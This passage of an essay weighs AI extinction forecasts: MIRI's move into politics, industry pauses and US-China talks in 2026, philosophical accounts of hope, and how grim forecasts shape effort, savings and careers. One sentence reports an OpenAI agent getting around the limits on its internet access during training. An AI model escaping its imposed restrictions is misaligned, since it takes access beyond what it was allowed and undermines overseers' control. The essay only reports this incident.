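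Pessimists about the bomb have been wrong so far, too. Days after Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, the editor of The Nation, argued that unless an international body took charge of the weapon, the end of humanity was only a matter of time. No such body ever did, and humanity is still here 80 years later. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* declines to call her wrong, given the close calls since and the state of the world now. She could still be right or wrong, because a small yearly risk can go decades without causing a catastrophe. At 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years is 67%.

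The history therefore suggests that rivals who distrust each other can sometimes agree to limit a weapon, though usually late and never completely. Such limits were enough to prevent nuclear war because a country can own a bomb without using it, but they might not be enough if the first superintelligence is dangerous as soon as it exists.

### MIRI changes its mind about politics

In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky predicted that a few people would understand the danger, and that "nobody's going to listen to those people, in the end". Even if the most worried companies did listen, he expected another company to carry on developing AI.

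In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods improved. He wrote that countries that joined should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He later clarified that he hadn't proposed using nuclear weapons first. He accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that his would be extraordinary, but he pointed to Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

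Two days later he added that he didn't expect anyone to adopt the proposal, and that he expected everyone to die. He had published it because friends told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard about the danger of advanced AI, often said that maybe nobody should build it. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". When an interviewer asked what the article was for, he said he had assumed the idea had no popular support, and that maybe he was wrong.

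The article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a meeting on AI by asking attendees for their p(doom). In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and slightly more hopeful that governments might act. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

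A colleague at MIRI recorded their disagreement with the move, arguing that research was what the institute did best and that influencing companies would achieve more in the next few years than seeking regulation. A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would fail in politics and only discourage people from doing technical work.

Yudkowsky's forecast that nobody would listen was wrong about the public, at least for a while. He had based it mostly on conversations with people in and around the AI industry, and one article was enough to show that others reacted differently. People who give up on politics often haven't tested their forecasts about what voters or officials will accept, though these are much easier to test than forecasts about superintelligence.

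The evidence for MIRI's new strategy is weaker than that may suggest. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says public concern faded after 2023 as people began using AI for work, school and children's parties. Yudkowsky and Soares had earlier told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against his push to make models ever larger, according to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* on their website, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. None of the three took the advice. Getting people to listen is also only the first step, and the second half of the 2022 forecast, that a less cautious company would carry on, is still untested.

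Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was MIRI's largest attempt at persuasion. According to Astral Codex Ten, more cautious campaigners like to stay on good terms with governments and companies, while MIRI is betting that the public is tired of hedging and will respond to a plain case. Despite its title, the book holds out hope. The publisher advertised it with the line "it’s not too late to change course", and the fourteenth chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope".

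Reviewers at the University of Texas, writing for Ethics Unwrapped, felt unable to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone. But they were less optimistic that people could change course than Yudkowsky and Soares, who are two of the gloomiest people in the field. The reviewers thought that fear of missing out, and the billions already spent, would keep companies and governments pursuing superintelligence. Someone can therefore be unsure about p(doom) and still be close to fatalistic about politics.

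MIRI has since set out an agreement it wants governments to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances while people keep the AI applications they already use. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the agreement would work mainly by limiting the scale of training and restricting some research. In a talk on the plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that verification would be difficult, especially telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. Grace's games also rest on an assumption about inspection, and whether it holds is partly a technical question. Inspectors can count the many specialised chips that large training runs need, but a new training method that needs fewer chips is much harder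 to detect.

MIRI now acts like a campaign group. Its staff have appeared on Fox News and at a CNBC summit for chief executives, and it has started a channel for AI news, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). According to another update, MIRI gave away 1,000 copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

### What companies and governments did in 2026

The calls to slow down in 2026 came from inside the industry. They included an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September essay by Amodei. He argued that companies should voluntarily slow their models' gains in capability, and that independent evaluators with real access should check whether safety work is keeping up. Altman agreed and promised to let such evaluators into OpenAI as well, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

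Companies also stopped some work without waiting for their rivals. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, after an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, the company said it would pause other training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also withheld its newest model over safety concerns.

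These pauses refute the strongest version of the race argument, which holds that no company can ever risk stopping first. They are much weaker evidence that companies would hold back for years. Most were short, and they followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits or lost customers, so stopping was partly in the companies' own interest. A company may pause to fix a fault and then continue as fast as before.

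In February, seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This made the race argument company policy. The policy and the essay are consistent if Anthropic is playing the game in the 50% column, where a developer stops only if the others do. An outsider can't easily tell such a company from one that doesn't intend to stop and wants to blame its rivals. Inspection would also help outsiders tell the difference.

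President Trump treats the contest as an ordinary arms race. Kluth quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Days later, the heads of leading AI companies met at the White House and agreed to internal controls, outside audits and more oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) still called it "a useful start". The editorial rejects the extinction forecasts, yet it asks Congress to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and to clarify who pays for the harm they do, which are laws that people can support without agreeing on p(doom).

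The Orlando Sentinel's *Out Of Control* (1 October 2026) complained that legislators had answered Amodei with hearings and statements, and that no limits were in sight. It also called the fear of falling behind a less scrupulous rival "a familiar excuse", which arms makers have used for centuries. The excuse may still be valid in a given case, depending on what the rival would do.

For the United States, the rival is China. Just before Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Friedman wrote in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI* that the two countries trusted each other so little that deep collaboration would take a miracle. The summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a promise of regular talks, with the next round due by November. Friedman wanted far more, starting with the two countries jointly defending power grids and water systems. But the summit still achieved more than we would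 expect if the countries were only racing, and inspectors would later need a channel for incidents, among other things.

Grace pointed out that if fear of China is all that stops the United States from accepting limits, then China is in an excellent position to propose them. A memo that MIRI updated on 13 October collects official Chinese statements since 2017 that signal a willingness to cooperate on governing AI. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind in a race has an obvious reason to suggest that everybody slow down. Still, they make it harder to claim that China would refuse a serious offer, which nobody has yet made.

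More than half of the AI researchers in the survey Sandle reported favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work, so many of the people expected to build superintelligence "whatever anyone does" would apparently prefer that nobody built it. Their answers don't show that they would quit, and a company could continue with the minority who disagree. But if they keep working only because they expect everyone else to, they are in the same position as developer A in the 50% column, and a credible promise that the others would stop might change what they do.

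## Trying hard without expecting to succeed

MIRI worked hard on politics in 2024 although it thought the work was very unlikely to save humanity. Some people suspect that anyone who works that hard must secretly expect to succeed, or will stop once they fully accept the forecast. If they are right, people facing poor odds can't be honest with themselves about those odds and also keep working hard.

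Marta does have to believe that survival is possible. Someone who knew that nothing could save humanity might go through the motions, but she couldn't seriously try to save it. Marta puts the chance of survival at 10%, so she can still hope.

### What hope adds to the odds

Most philosophers start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) calls the standard account, in which hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. The chance can be tiny. An optimist, by contrast, thinks the good outcome is more likely than not. Someone who hopes for a miraculous cure usually isn't an optimist in this sense.

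The standard account of hope can't explain why only Marta still works on the problem. By its definition, Marta, Ines, Ravi and even Tom all hope that humanity will survive, because all four want to live and put the chance at 10%.

The philosopher Adrienne Martin presses this objection in her book *How We Hope* with a story about two cancer patients, which Stonestreet retells in a review of the same name. Alan and Bess have run out of standard treatments. Both badly want to be cured, and both join an early drug trial knowing that the drug has a 1% chance of helping them. Alan says he joined to help future patients, while Bess says she joined for the 1% chance. They agree on the odds and want the cure equally, yet Bess hopes for it more than Alan does.

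Martin explains the difference by how Bess regards her 1% chance. Bess considers it high enough to permit hopeful activities, such as making plans or imagining her recovery, and she treats her wish for a cure as a reason to do them. She would be misreading the evidence if she thought her chance was 30%, but what a 1% chance permits depends on what else a person is trying to do. It might be reasonable for one patient to make plans for next year and for another only to daydream.

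Marta and Ines could differ in the same way without either misjudging the odds. Marta treats a 10% chance of survival as good enough to build a career around, while Ines, given the same odds, might only donate and write to her MP.

Chignell reports that nearly all philosophers find the standard account inadequate, but that they agree little about what should replace it. On his own proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a hopeful person tends to focus on the fact that the outcome is possible, while a despairing person focuses on the fact that it is unlikely. Ariel Meirav thinks the difference lies in how people see whatever the outcome depends on. On that view, someone who thinks well of the governments that will decide about AI can hope, and someone who doesn't will despair. This seems too strict, since people under a bad government often hope that things will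 improve.

Philip Pettit's account is riskier. He thinks hoping for something in earnest means acting as if it will happen, or as if it has a good chance, even though you don't believe that. This is close to the reasoning of the planner who says "we're dead unless *X*, so assume *X*". Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves this way, and that they take the chances as they are and think them good enough to justify trying. Martin's account suits Marta better, because Marta can hope in that sense and still tell a parliamentary committee what she really expects.

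Stonestreet also questions Martin's account. People say "I can't help hoping", sometimes about things they think they shouldn't hope for. If Alan caught himself planning next summer while believing he shouldn't, his reasons would not be controlling his hope. People who study AI may likewise be unable to hope, or to stop hoping, when someone advises them to.

### James's climber

The American philosopher William James thought that believing you will succeed could sometimes bring about the success. In essays collected in 1897, he imagines a climber in the Alps whose only way out of a bad position is a terrible leap. The climber has never tried such a leap, so he has no evidence that he can make it. If he trusts himself, his feet will be steady and he may land safely, but if he waits for proof, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

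Suppose that a jumper's chance of landing is 20% if he is certain he'll fall and 80% if he is certain he'll land, and that it rises evenly in between. His confidence is then accurate only at 50%. If he is certain he'll land, he overestimates his chance by 20 percentage points, but it would be pedantic to correct him, because he is also 30 points more likely to live than if he had judged it accurately.

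According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James sets three conditions for believing something without enough evidence: science can't settle the question, the belief might be true, and we are better off for holding it. Marta might think that "humanity will survive" meets all three, because nobody can settle it in advance, it might be true, and she would sleep better if she believed it.

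But James's climber differs from Marta in two ways. The first is that his confidence directly affects the outcome, because his own legs carry out the leap, whereas an inventor's belief in an alignment method won't make it work any better on a superintelligence. Suppose Marta has the same equal share of the effort as Ines, a one in 500,000 chance of averting disaster. If raising her confidence in survival from 10% to 70% made her work 50% better, humanity's chance would improve by one in a million. The same increase in confidence would improve the climber's chance by 36 percentage points.

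The second difference is that the climber has nothing left to decide. If there were a safe path down, overconfidence might kill him by making him jump instead of walk. Marta is always deciding what to work on, what to tell officials and whether to change jobs, and a false belief that survival is likely would affect each decision.

James's argument does carry over to some parts of the problem. He applied it to trust between people, and a treaty depends on trust. Governments may all sign if each expects the others to, and none will if each expects the others to refuse. A diplomat who looks defeated could damage the negotiations. But very many people have to share the confidence, and Marta is only one of them. She can also help without pretending to be confident, for example by asking governments to promise to stop if their rivals do.

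Her self-confidence matters most in small tasks. Before she testifies to the committee, it may help her to feel sure that she'll speak well. That belief is only about the next hour, so she can hold it while putting p(doom) at 90%.

### How much bad news a persistent person may discount

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, consider people who have committed to a long project that starts to go badly. They argue that people often quit because they lose confidence that more effort will work, rather than because their willpower runs out. People who persevere therefore need "epistemic resilience", which means requiring stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before lowering their estimate of success.

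A person can put off revising an estimate without ignoring the evidence. Suppose Marta gives a new method for detecting deception in AI models a 20% chance of working, and each failed experiment is twice as likely if the method is hopeless as if it is sound. An observer who revised his estimate after every failure would be at 11% after one, 6% after two and 3% after three. Marta attributes the first two failures to early problems with the experiments and revises her estimate only after the third. If she then counts all three, she also arrives at 3%, a few weeks later than the observer, but she avoids the risk of abandoning a good method after one failure.

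A persistent researcher can wait before changing her mind, provided she keeps a record of her failures. If she instead dismisses each one because it proves little by itself, her estimate will still be 20% after ten failures, when the observer's will have fallen to about one in 4,000.

Morton and Paul conclude that resilient reasoning can be rational, although much of it isn't, and that people in severe poverty or under oppression might be irrational to rely on it. One likely reason is that persisting in a mistake for long would do them serious harm. An AI researcher with savings can spend an extra year on a failing method without much harm to herself, but if the work is short of people and time, the lost year may harm everyone else.

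*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a critique of their account, objects that it leaves people with two ways of weighing evidence, one before they commit to a goal and another afterwards, and asks how the two fit together. If Marta would have turned down the project at 3%, it is odd that having started should make the same 3% acceptable. Starting does change some things, since she now has the skills and equipment, but it doesn't make the failed experiments less informative.

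Even if Morton and Paul are entirely right, their account applies to setbacks in a person's own projects, where she may know better than an observer how much effort she has left. Most of the evidence behind a p(doom) concerns other people, such as the companies that release models and the governments that let them. Grit might justify Marta in being more patient with her method, but it gives her no reason to be slow to notice that a treaty has collapsed.

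### Changing your mind, your goal or yourself

Even if a reasonable person could work hard despite poor odds, real people may find it unbearable. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) recalls Yudkowsky saying that most people, though not he himself, can't work hard on a plan that they feel has less than a 70% chance. Ruby was recalling an old social media post, so the number is a second-hand guess. It matches the confidence that Raemon's puzzle players had in their failed guesses, perhaps because they needed that much to begin.

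One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 post listed three options for someone who cares about survival but sees no plan with a decent chance. You can change your psychology, so that long odds no longer discourage you. You can change your belief and decide that some plan probably will work. Or you can change your goal from survival to something you can reach, which was the purpose of Yudkowsky's talk of dignity. The reader thought the first option was best but very hard, and preferred the third to the second because one false belief leads to others. Someone who decides that survival is likely also has to believe something about how it will happen, perhaps that companies will hold back dangerous models, and will then make worse predictions about companies.

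A new goal can also mislead Marta, even if it isn't bits of log-odds. She is 80% sure she can publish a new test by June, which is encouraging, but by then she may have forgotten to ask whether anyone will use it.

Another writer in the same discussion thinks that the search for an escape confuses expecting to win, feeling good about the work and working hard, which are separate things. In the writer's example, Alice, Bob and Carol all work hard. Alice gives her plan an 80% chance and feels good about it. Bob gives his less than 10%, but he is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking on something so difficult. Carol shares Bob's forecast but is frustrated with herself and everyone around her. She may keep working hard out of habit, or because she has someone to protect. On this view, people who said that MIRI had given up in 2022 had noticed that it had lost hope, and assumed that it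 must also feel bad about its work and have stopped trying hard.

The example shows that these three things can vary independently, though it doesn't show how long Carol can keep going. In essays written years before his book with Yudkowsky, Nate Soares offers advice for becoming more like Bob. He recommends that people stop matching their mood to the overall state of the world. The world has always contained enough misery to justify permanent gloom, and a mood that never changes can't alert you to anything new. A person can change her plans in response to a worse forecast without becoming gloomier.

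### Three people who expect the worst

Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. He gives his full answer in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), but warns that it probably won't help anyone. As a fiction writer, he finds the character who goes mad as doom approaches too predictable, and he doesn't want to be that character. He also refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. As a teenager he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now regards as a mistake. He worked out what he had got wrong and changed his approach, but he saw no point in making a show of remorse when he could be working on the problem.

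His third method is deciding to stay sane, which he distinguishes from James's kind of faith. When he can't get out of bed, he sometimes pictures himself getting up and lets the picture turn into movement. This feels like a prediction that he will get up, but he treats it as a plan and doesn't talk himself into a higher estimate of his chances. He also refuses to picture himself falling apart when the news gets worse, because he thinks people do some foolish things only because they expected to. He keeps the question of what is true separate from the question of which beliefs would be useful. He concedes that persuading oneself of a self-fulfilling prophecy may work, but thinks nobody needs to do it that way.

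This could have helped the climber too. He could picture his feet landing on the far ledge without forming any opinion about his odds.

A reader objected that the hard part of staying sane is knowing what to do, especially for someone whose sense of purpose assumed that the world would outlast them. Yudkowsky replied that staying still and dying quietly is a better plan than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better one can switch to it. Another reader, who was anxious about everyone dying, found nothing in the post that addressed the anxiety. A girlfriend's suggestion had helped instead, which was to stop reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, before bed.

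Ruby compares his grief to that of having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone he knows has it, including his baby daughter. He won't believe something just because it is comforting. He also won't arrange his life so that he never thinks about the danger, since a belief you never think about is little more use than not having it. He tries to accept the feelings that follow. He says that fighting them makes them worse, but if he leaves them alone, they often fade into the background and he can enjoy a drive or a meal.

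He has also noticed that pessimism can be comforting. Many people would rather be sure of something bad than uncertain about something less bad, and he feels tempted to raise his own p(doom) so that he can stop wondering. Bad news also hurts less if you have already given up. He adds that depressed people tend to make darker predictions, so a low mood can be a cause of a pessimistic forecast as well as a result of it. Someone who notices that her p(doom) has risen from 90% to 99% after a miserable month should check whether anything she learned about AI that month justifies the change.

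Ruby still gives humanity perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of survival, and describes his work as "creating space for miracles". Martin discusses a related idea in her book, using the example of Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people. As settlers took over, the Crow's traditional life of hunting and warfare was becoming impossible. Plenty Coups could not imagine what a good life for his people would look like afterwards, but he hoped for one anyway. As Stonestreet explains, this kind of hope is hard to disappoint because no particular event counts as its failure. It also gives no one a reason to exaggerate the chances of a favourite plan. But Ruby can't use it to work out which work would create that space, so he still needs ordinary reasoning about what might go right.

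Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that constantly keeping the danger in mind mostly does harm. She used to feel that refusing to live normally was a way of fighting the threat, but she now calls this a delusion. In her experience, people who feel a sense of urgency make poor campaigners. They get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation, and hope instead for a video that changes everyone's mind within weeks. Some keep saying that they only have to hold out for three years, after which they will have won or died, and a few are so worn out that dying begins to seem like a relief. Elmore wants people to settle in for a long campaign and have good lives while they do their part.

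A reader asked whether this meant nobody should work on the possibility that AI arrives very soon. Elmore answered that many people who say they are doing so are only panicking. To compare the two approaches, suppose that frantic activity achieves one unit of progress immediately, while a patient campaign achieves three units, but only after five years. If there is a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives before then, the campaign achieves 1.8 units on average. It remains the better choice unless that chance is above two-thirds. Elmore expects her campaign to produce some results along the way, so the real threshold would be higher.

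Ruby and Elmore disagree most directly about how much to think about the danger. Ruby believes nearly everyone does so too little, and he would rather err by doing it too much, even if it hurts him. Elmore would say that his suffering doesn't reduce the risk. She seems right about that, though Ruby doesn't recommend thinking about doom every minute either. Thinking about the danger is worthwhile when it might change a decision. Marta could change her plans for the year after spending an hour working out whether her tests still affect what companies do, but a fortieth hour of picturing the end won't change them.

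Ruby makes room for grief and thinks that some depression is normal, perhaps even healthy, as long as a person doesn't get stuck in it, whereas Yudkowsky suspects that telling people it is natural to break down makes them more likely to. Both could be right about different people. One reader thought that Ruby's resolve to keep looking resembled an obsessive disorder, and suggested spending a minute or two practising the opposite thought, that p(doom) is close to zero. Someone in real distress would do better to see a doctor or therapist than to rely on either essay.

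All of this advice comes from people who are still working, or at least still writing. People who tried the same methods and failed are less likely to have published a guide, so readers can't tell from the guides how often the methods work.

### Pensions, degrees and children

The Irish Times asked why anyone would still invest in a pension, but did not calculate how the risk of an AI disaster changes a pension's value. If *q* is the probability of a disaster before you retire, and the disaster would make the money useless to you, the expected value of a contribution falls by the fraction *q*. The table shows this for someone who pays in $1,000 thirty years before retiring and earns 5% a year after inflation. The last row assumes she would split her money evenly between now and retirement if there were no risk of disaster, and that each doubling of her spending matters as much to her now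 as in retirement. The share she should keep for retirement is then (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*).

| | No AI risk | *q* = 10% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of $1,000 at retirement | $4,322 | $3,890 | $432 |
| Same effect as a yearly fee of | 0% | 0.35% | 7.4% |
| Share of money to keep for retirement | 50% | 47% | 9% |

At 10%, the risk has about the same effect as the fees of a slightly expensive pension fund, which don't stop people from saving. At 90%, she can expect to get back less than half of what she put in, so it makes sense to spend most of the money now. She should still save some of it, because she will need an income if she lives to retire.

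The right *q* covers only disasters that come before retirement, unlike the p(doom) that people quote, so a 62-year-old should use a much lower figure than a 30-year-old with the same view of AI. It also leaves out futures in which people lose control of the world but go on living in it, where a pension might or might not be worth something. And if AI goes very well, everyone may be so rich that savings hardly matter, which would be a reason to save less unrelated to doom.

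Saving needlessly would also harm Marta less than saving too little. If she saves and the world ends when she is 45, she will have missed some holidays, but if she spends everything and the world doesn't end, she could be poor for twenty years with no way to earn the money back. Saving is the safer choice whenever being poor in old age would be more than *q*/(1 − *q*) times as bad as going without now. That threshold is one-ninth when *q* is 10%, which almost anyone's preferences would meet, and nine when *q* is 90%. So even a person who expects disaster might keep up a basic pension, especially if her employer matches her contributions, and cut only her other saving.

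She may also change her mind. Her forecast of 90% could fall to 40% in five years, after a treaty or a research breakthrough, and she would then want to be able to reverse her earlier decisions. For example, a student who takes a year's leave instead of withdrawing can return without the risk of having lost her place.

A short horizon reduces the value of a degree much less than that of a pension. Suppose a student has two years left of her degree, expects to work for 28 years after that, and puts the risk of disaster at 90% over the whole 30 years, with the same risk each year. The chance of disaster before she graduates is only about 14%. She can expect about nine and a half working years afterwards instead of 28. If the degree makes those years noticeably better, it's still worth two years of study.

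People are most tempted to do something drastic when a frightening forecast is new. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), which Ruby wrote within about two weeks of Yudkowsky's post on dying with dignity, advised readers to be gentle with themselves and not to act rashly, since even the shortest forecasts left years rather than weeks. One reader answered that the forum seemed to want him to quit his job and take out loans for an advanced degree in machine learning, and that he couldn't judge whether it was right. Another admitted that the right blogs could probably make him just as alarmed about hyperinflation or climate change. Ruby replied that a person should be quite convinced before borrowing money to study. Others pointed out that many useful jobs didn't need the degree, and that some funders would pay for a trial period.

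A short trial of the work is good advice at almost any p(doom). Ines will learn more about whether she can contribute from three months on a small project than from another year of reading forecasts, and her insurance job may still be there afterward.

Decisions about having children differ from decisions about a pension, which pays out only at the end, because every year of a childhood is worth something even if disaster comes early. Ruby became a father in 2024, already expecting the worst, and he isn't sure that his daughter will reach adolescence. His wife wrote the baby a letter saying that they might not be able to offer her a good world, but hoped to offer her a good childhood. Other people would think it wrong to have a child with that expectation, or would decide that they couldn't bear it. For those who want children, waiting for the risk to pass is also hard to undo after a certain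 age.

### Stopping for a while

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky described trying less hard as a decision. He had overworked earlier, when survival still looked about 50% likely, and he called this borrowing against his future. He knew at the time that he couldn't keep it up, and he didn't regret it afterwards.

His reasoning follows from the logistic curve. A person who can work to exhaustion for only so many years should spend them where the curve is steep. Ruby draws the same conclusion and would sacrifice less of the present when the odds are very low. He credits a friend with the idea of a bargain between your selves in different possible worlds, in which you work harder in the worlds where work achieves more and take more evenings off in the others.

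One weakness of the argument is that people have to know where they are on the curve, and even a small chance that the odds are better than they look can justify a lot of effort. Anyone who rests for this reason also has to believe that a better moment has passed or may still come. If the odds are 1% now and will only fall, they gain nothing by saving their strength. But if a treaty might suddenly become possible in 2028, it would be a pity to have exhausted themselves in 2026 on something that hardly mattered.

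Rest can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about output. A person who works 70 hours a week for two years and then can't work at all for three has averaged 28 hours a week over the five. Someone who works 40 hours a week throughout has done over 40% more. The real gap is probably larger, because people tend to get less done in the seventieth hour of a week than in the tenth. Overwork can also do much worse harm than lost hours. One former devotee of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, describes going from wanting to help to needing to help, then living to help, and finally wanting to die, before helping became one part of a fuller life.

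Ruby thinks that a good person wouldn't quit altogether and retire to the countryside, because nobody can be certain enough that the effort is useless. That may accurately describe what he could live with, but it is too demanding as a rule for everyone, since most people never joined the effort and nobody thinks that all of them are bad.

Ravi, who held Marta's job before her, could have asked for shorter hours or six months' leave. He may have been too tired for either to help, and if so, that was a good enough reason to leave. The risk for someone in his position is that he will want a more impressive reason and gradually adopt Tom's view that nothing anyone does could matter. He can say he was tired without changing his estimate of what the work is worth to the people still doing it.

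## Whether grim forecasts make people give up

Ravi stopped because he was worn out. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, worries about people who never start trying because they keep hearing that humanity is finished. If he is right, publishing a grim forecast can lower the chance of survival, even if the forecast is accurate.

### The charge against talk of doom

In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker describes several ways apocalyptic warnings can do harm. False alarms can cause disasters, as when fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. People can also worry about only so many things, so exotic dangers compete for attention with climate change and nuclear war. But he thinks the greatest danger is that reasonable people will decide that "humanity is screwed", a phrase from a New York Times article, and see no reason to sacrifice anything.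 Pinker (2019) explained in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* that he used the phrase to introduce "fatalism and its dangers". He fears that pessimists like Marta will become fatalists like Tom.

Pinker's evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that people should focus on themselves and their loved ones because the world's prospects are so bleak. This is weak support, because Pinker doesn't say how many of the other respondents agreed, and people who already care mainly about their own families may find a grim view of the world convenient. Someone could also agree with the statement and still vote for a treaty.

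Pinker adds that few writers on technological risk think about how "the drumbeat of doom" affects people. One of those writers objected in *A Detailed Critique of One Section*, citing an earlier book that endorsed "conditional optimism", the economist Paul Romer's term for the belief that things can go well if people do the necessary work.

Pinker returned to the subject in September 2026, when he declined the blogger Scott Alexander's challenge to a public debate on AI and extinction. The subtitle of his reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), includes the phrase "doomerism may be counterproductive". According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously. He thinks that careful engineering and independent oversight would help with those dangers, but that doom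 scenarios don't. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) also disputes the forecasts, including Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI wipes out humanity. But even an accurate forecast could discourage people, so the claim that grim forecasts cause apathy needs its own evidence.

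Véliz, the philosopher who called forecasters clueless, is more worried about how people react. She told The Irish Times that paying so much attention to these forecasts, and panicking over them, increases the risk. Frightened people can "get paralysed", or give power to undeserving leaders who promise safety. (The second reaction doesn't have to involve apathy, since a frightened person may campaign hard for a bad emergency law.) According to the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, where she works, she argues in her 2026 book *Prophecy* and a TED talk that predictions shape behaviour and can be self-fulfilling. In a podcast interview, *Prophecy and Prediction*, she acknowledges that they can also be self-defeating.

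These complaints cover several effects that can occur separately. Listeners may come to feel that they can't do anything. The forecast may reduce the effort that survival depends on, which would make it more likely to come true. It may also make AI sound so powerful that more people want to build it.

People could despair at a forecast without changing humanity's chances, if none of them would have worked on the problem anyway. A forecast could also reduce effort without making anyone despair, for example if it led a foundation to move its money from AI safety to malaria nets.

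### Warnings that attract people to AI

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the AI industry has benefited from its own warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men, and imply that AI is so dangerous precisely because it is the product of their genius. The warnings therefore also promote the companies to investors who believe this.

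Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, 72% wanted AI safety research to be given higher priority.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are a sales trick. But a sincere warning can also draw people into building AI. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming, and that careless people would build a deadly one, has a reason to start a careful company. IT之家 notes the irony that many of the people racing to build AI came from the group that had always warned about it. Nobody knows how many of them would have joined anyway, since AI also offered money and interesting problems. Whatever their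 motives, they didn't give up. If the warnings did bring them in, those warnings led them to work very hard at something that may have made matters worse.

### A forecast that helps to make itself true

A small model shows how a forecast could fulfil itself. Suppose that 1,000 people are able to help prevent an AI disaster. If *n* of them try, the chance of survival, in per cent, is

*S* = 5 + 0.05 × *n*.

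It is 5% if nobody tries and 55% if everyone does. A hundred of these people will try whatever the forecast, and another hundred never will. The other 800 will try only if survival looks likely enough to be worth the trouble. Some need a forecast of just over 20% and some need 40%, with the rest spread evenly in between. So if the published forecast *F* is between 20% and 40%, the number who try is

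*n* = 100 + 40 × (*F* − 20).

A forecast can be accurate because people believe it. For example, if forecasters put the chance of survival at 10%, only 100 people try, and with that many trying the chance is 10%. If they put it at 50%, 900 people try, and the chance is 50%.

A forecast of 30% would also be accurate, since 500 people would try, but it wouldn't last. In the table, forecasters start two percentage points below or above 30%, and each year they publish a new forecast based on how many people tried the year before.

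| Year | Forecast after a gloomy start | People who try | Forecast after a hopeful start | People who try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 420 | 32% | 580 |
| 2 | 26% | 340 | 34% | 660 |
| 3 | 22% | 180 | 38% | 820 |
| 4 | 14% | 100 | 46% | 900 |
| 5 | 10% | 100 | 50% | 900 |

A four-point difference in the forecast grows to 40 points. The forecast then stays at one of two stable outcomes, 10% or 50%, because a small error there no longer changes how many people try.

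The result depends on effort making a large difference. In the model, lowering the forecast by one point means 40 fewer volunteers, who would have added two points to the chance of survival. If each volunteer added only 0.02 points instead of 0.05, the loss would be 0.8 points, and the spiral wouldn't start by itself. The chance of survival would settle at 7% whatever the first forecast was.

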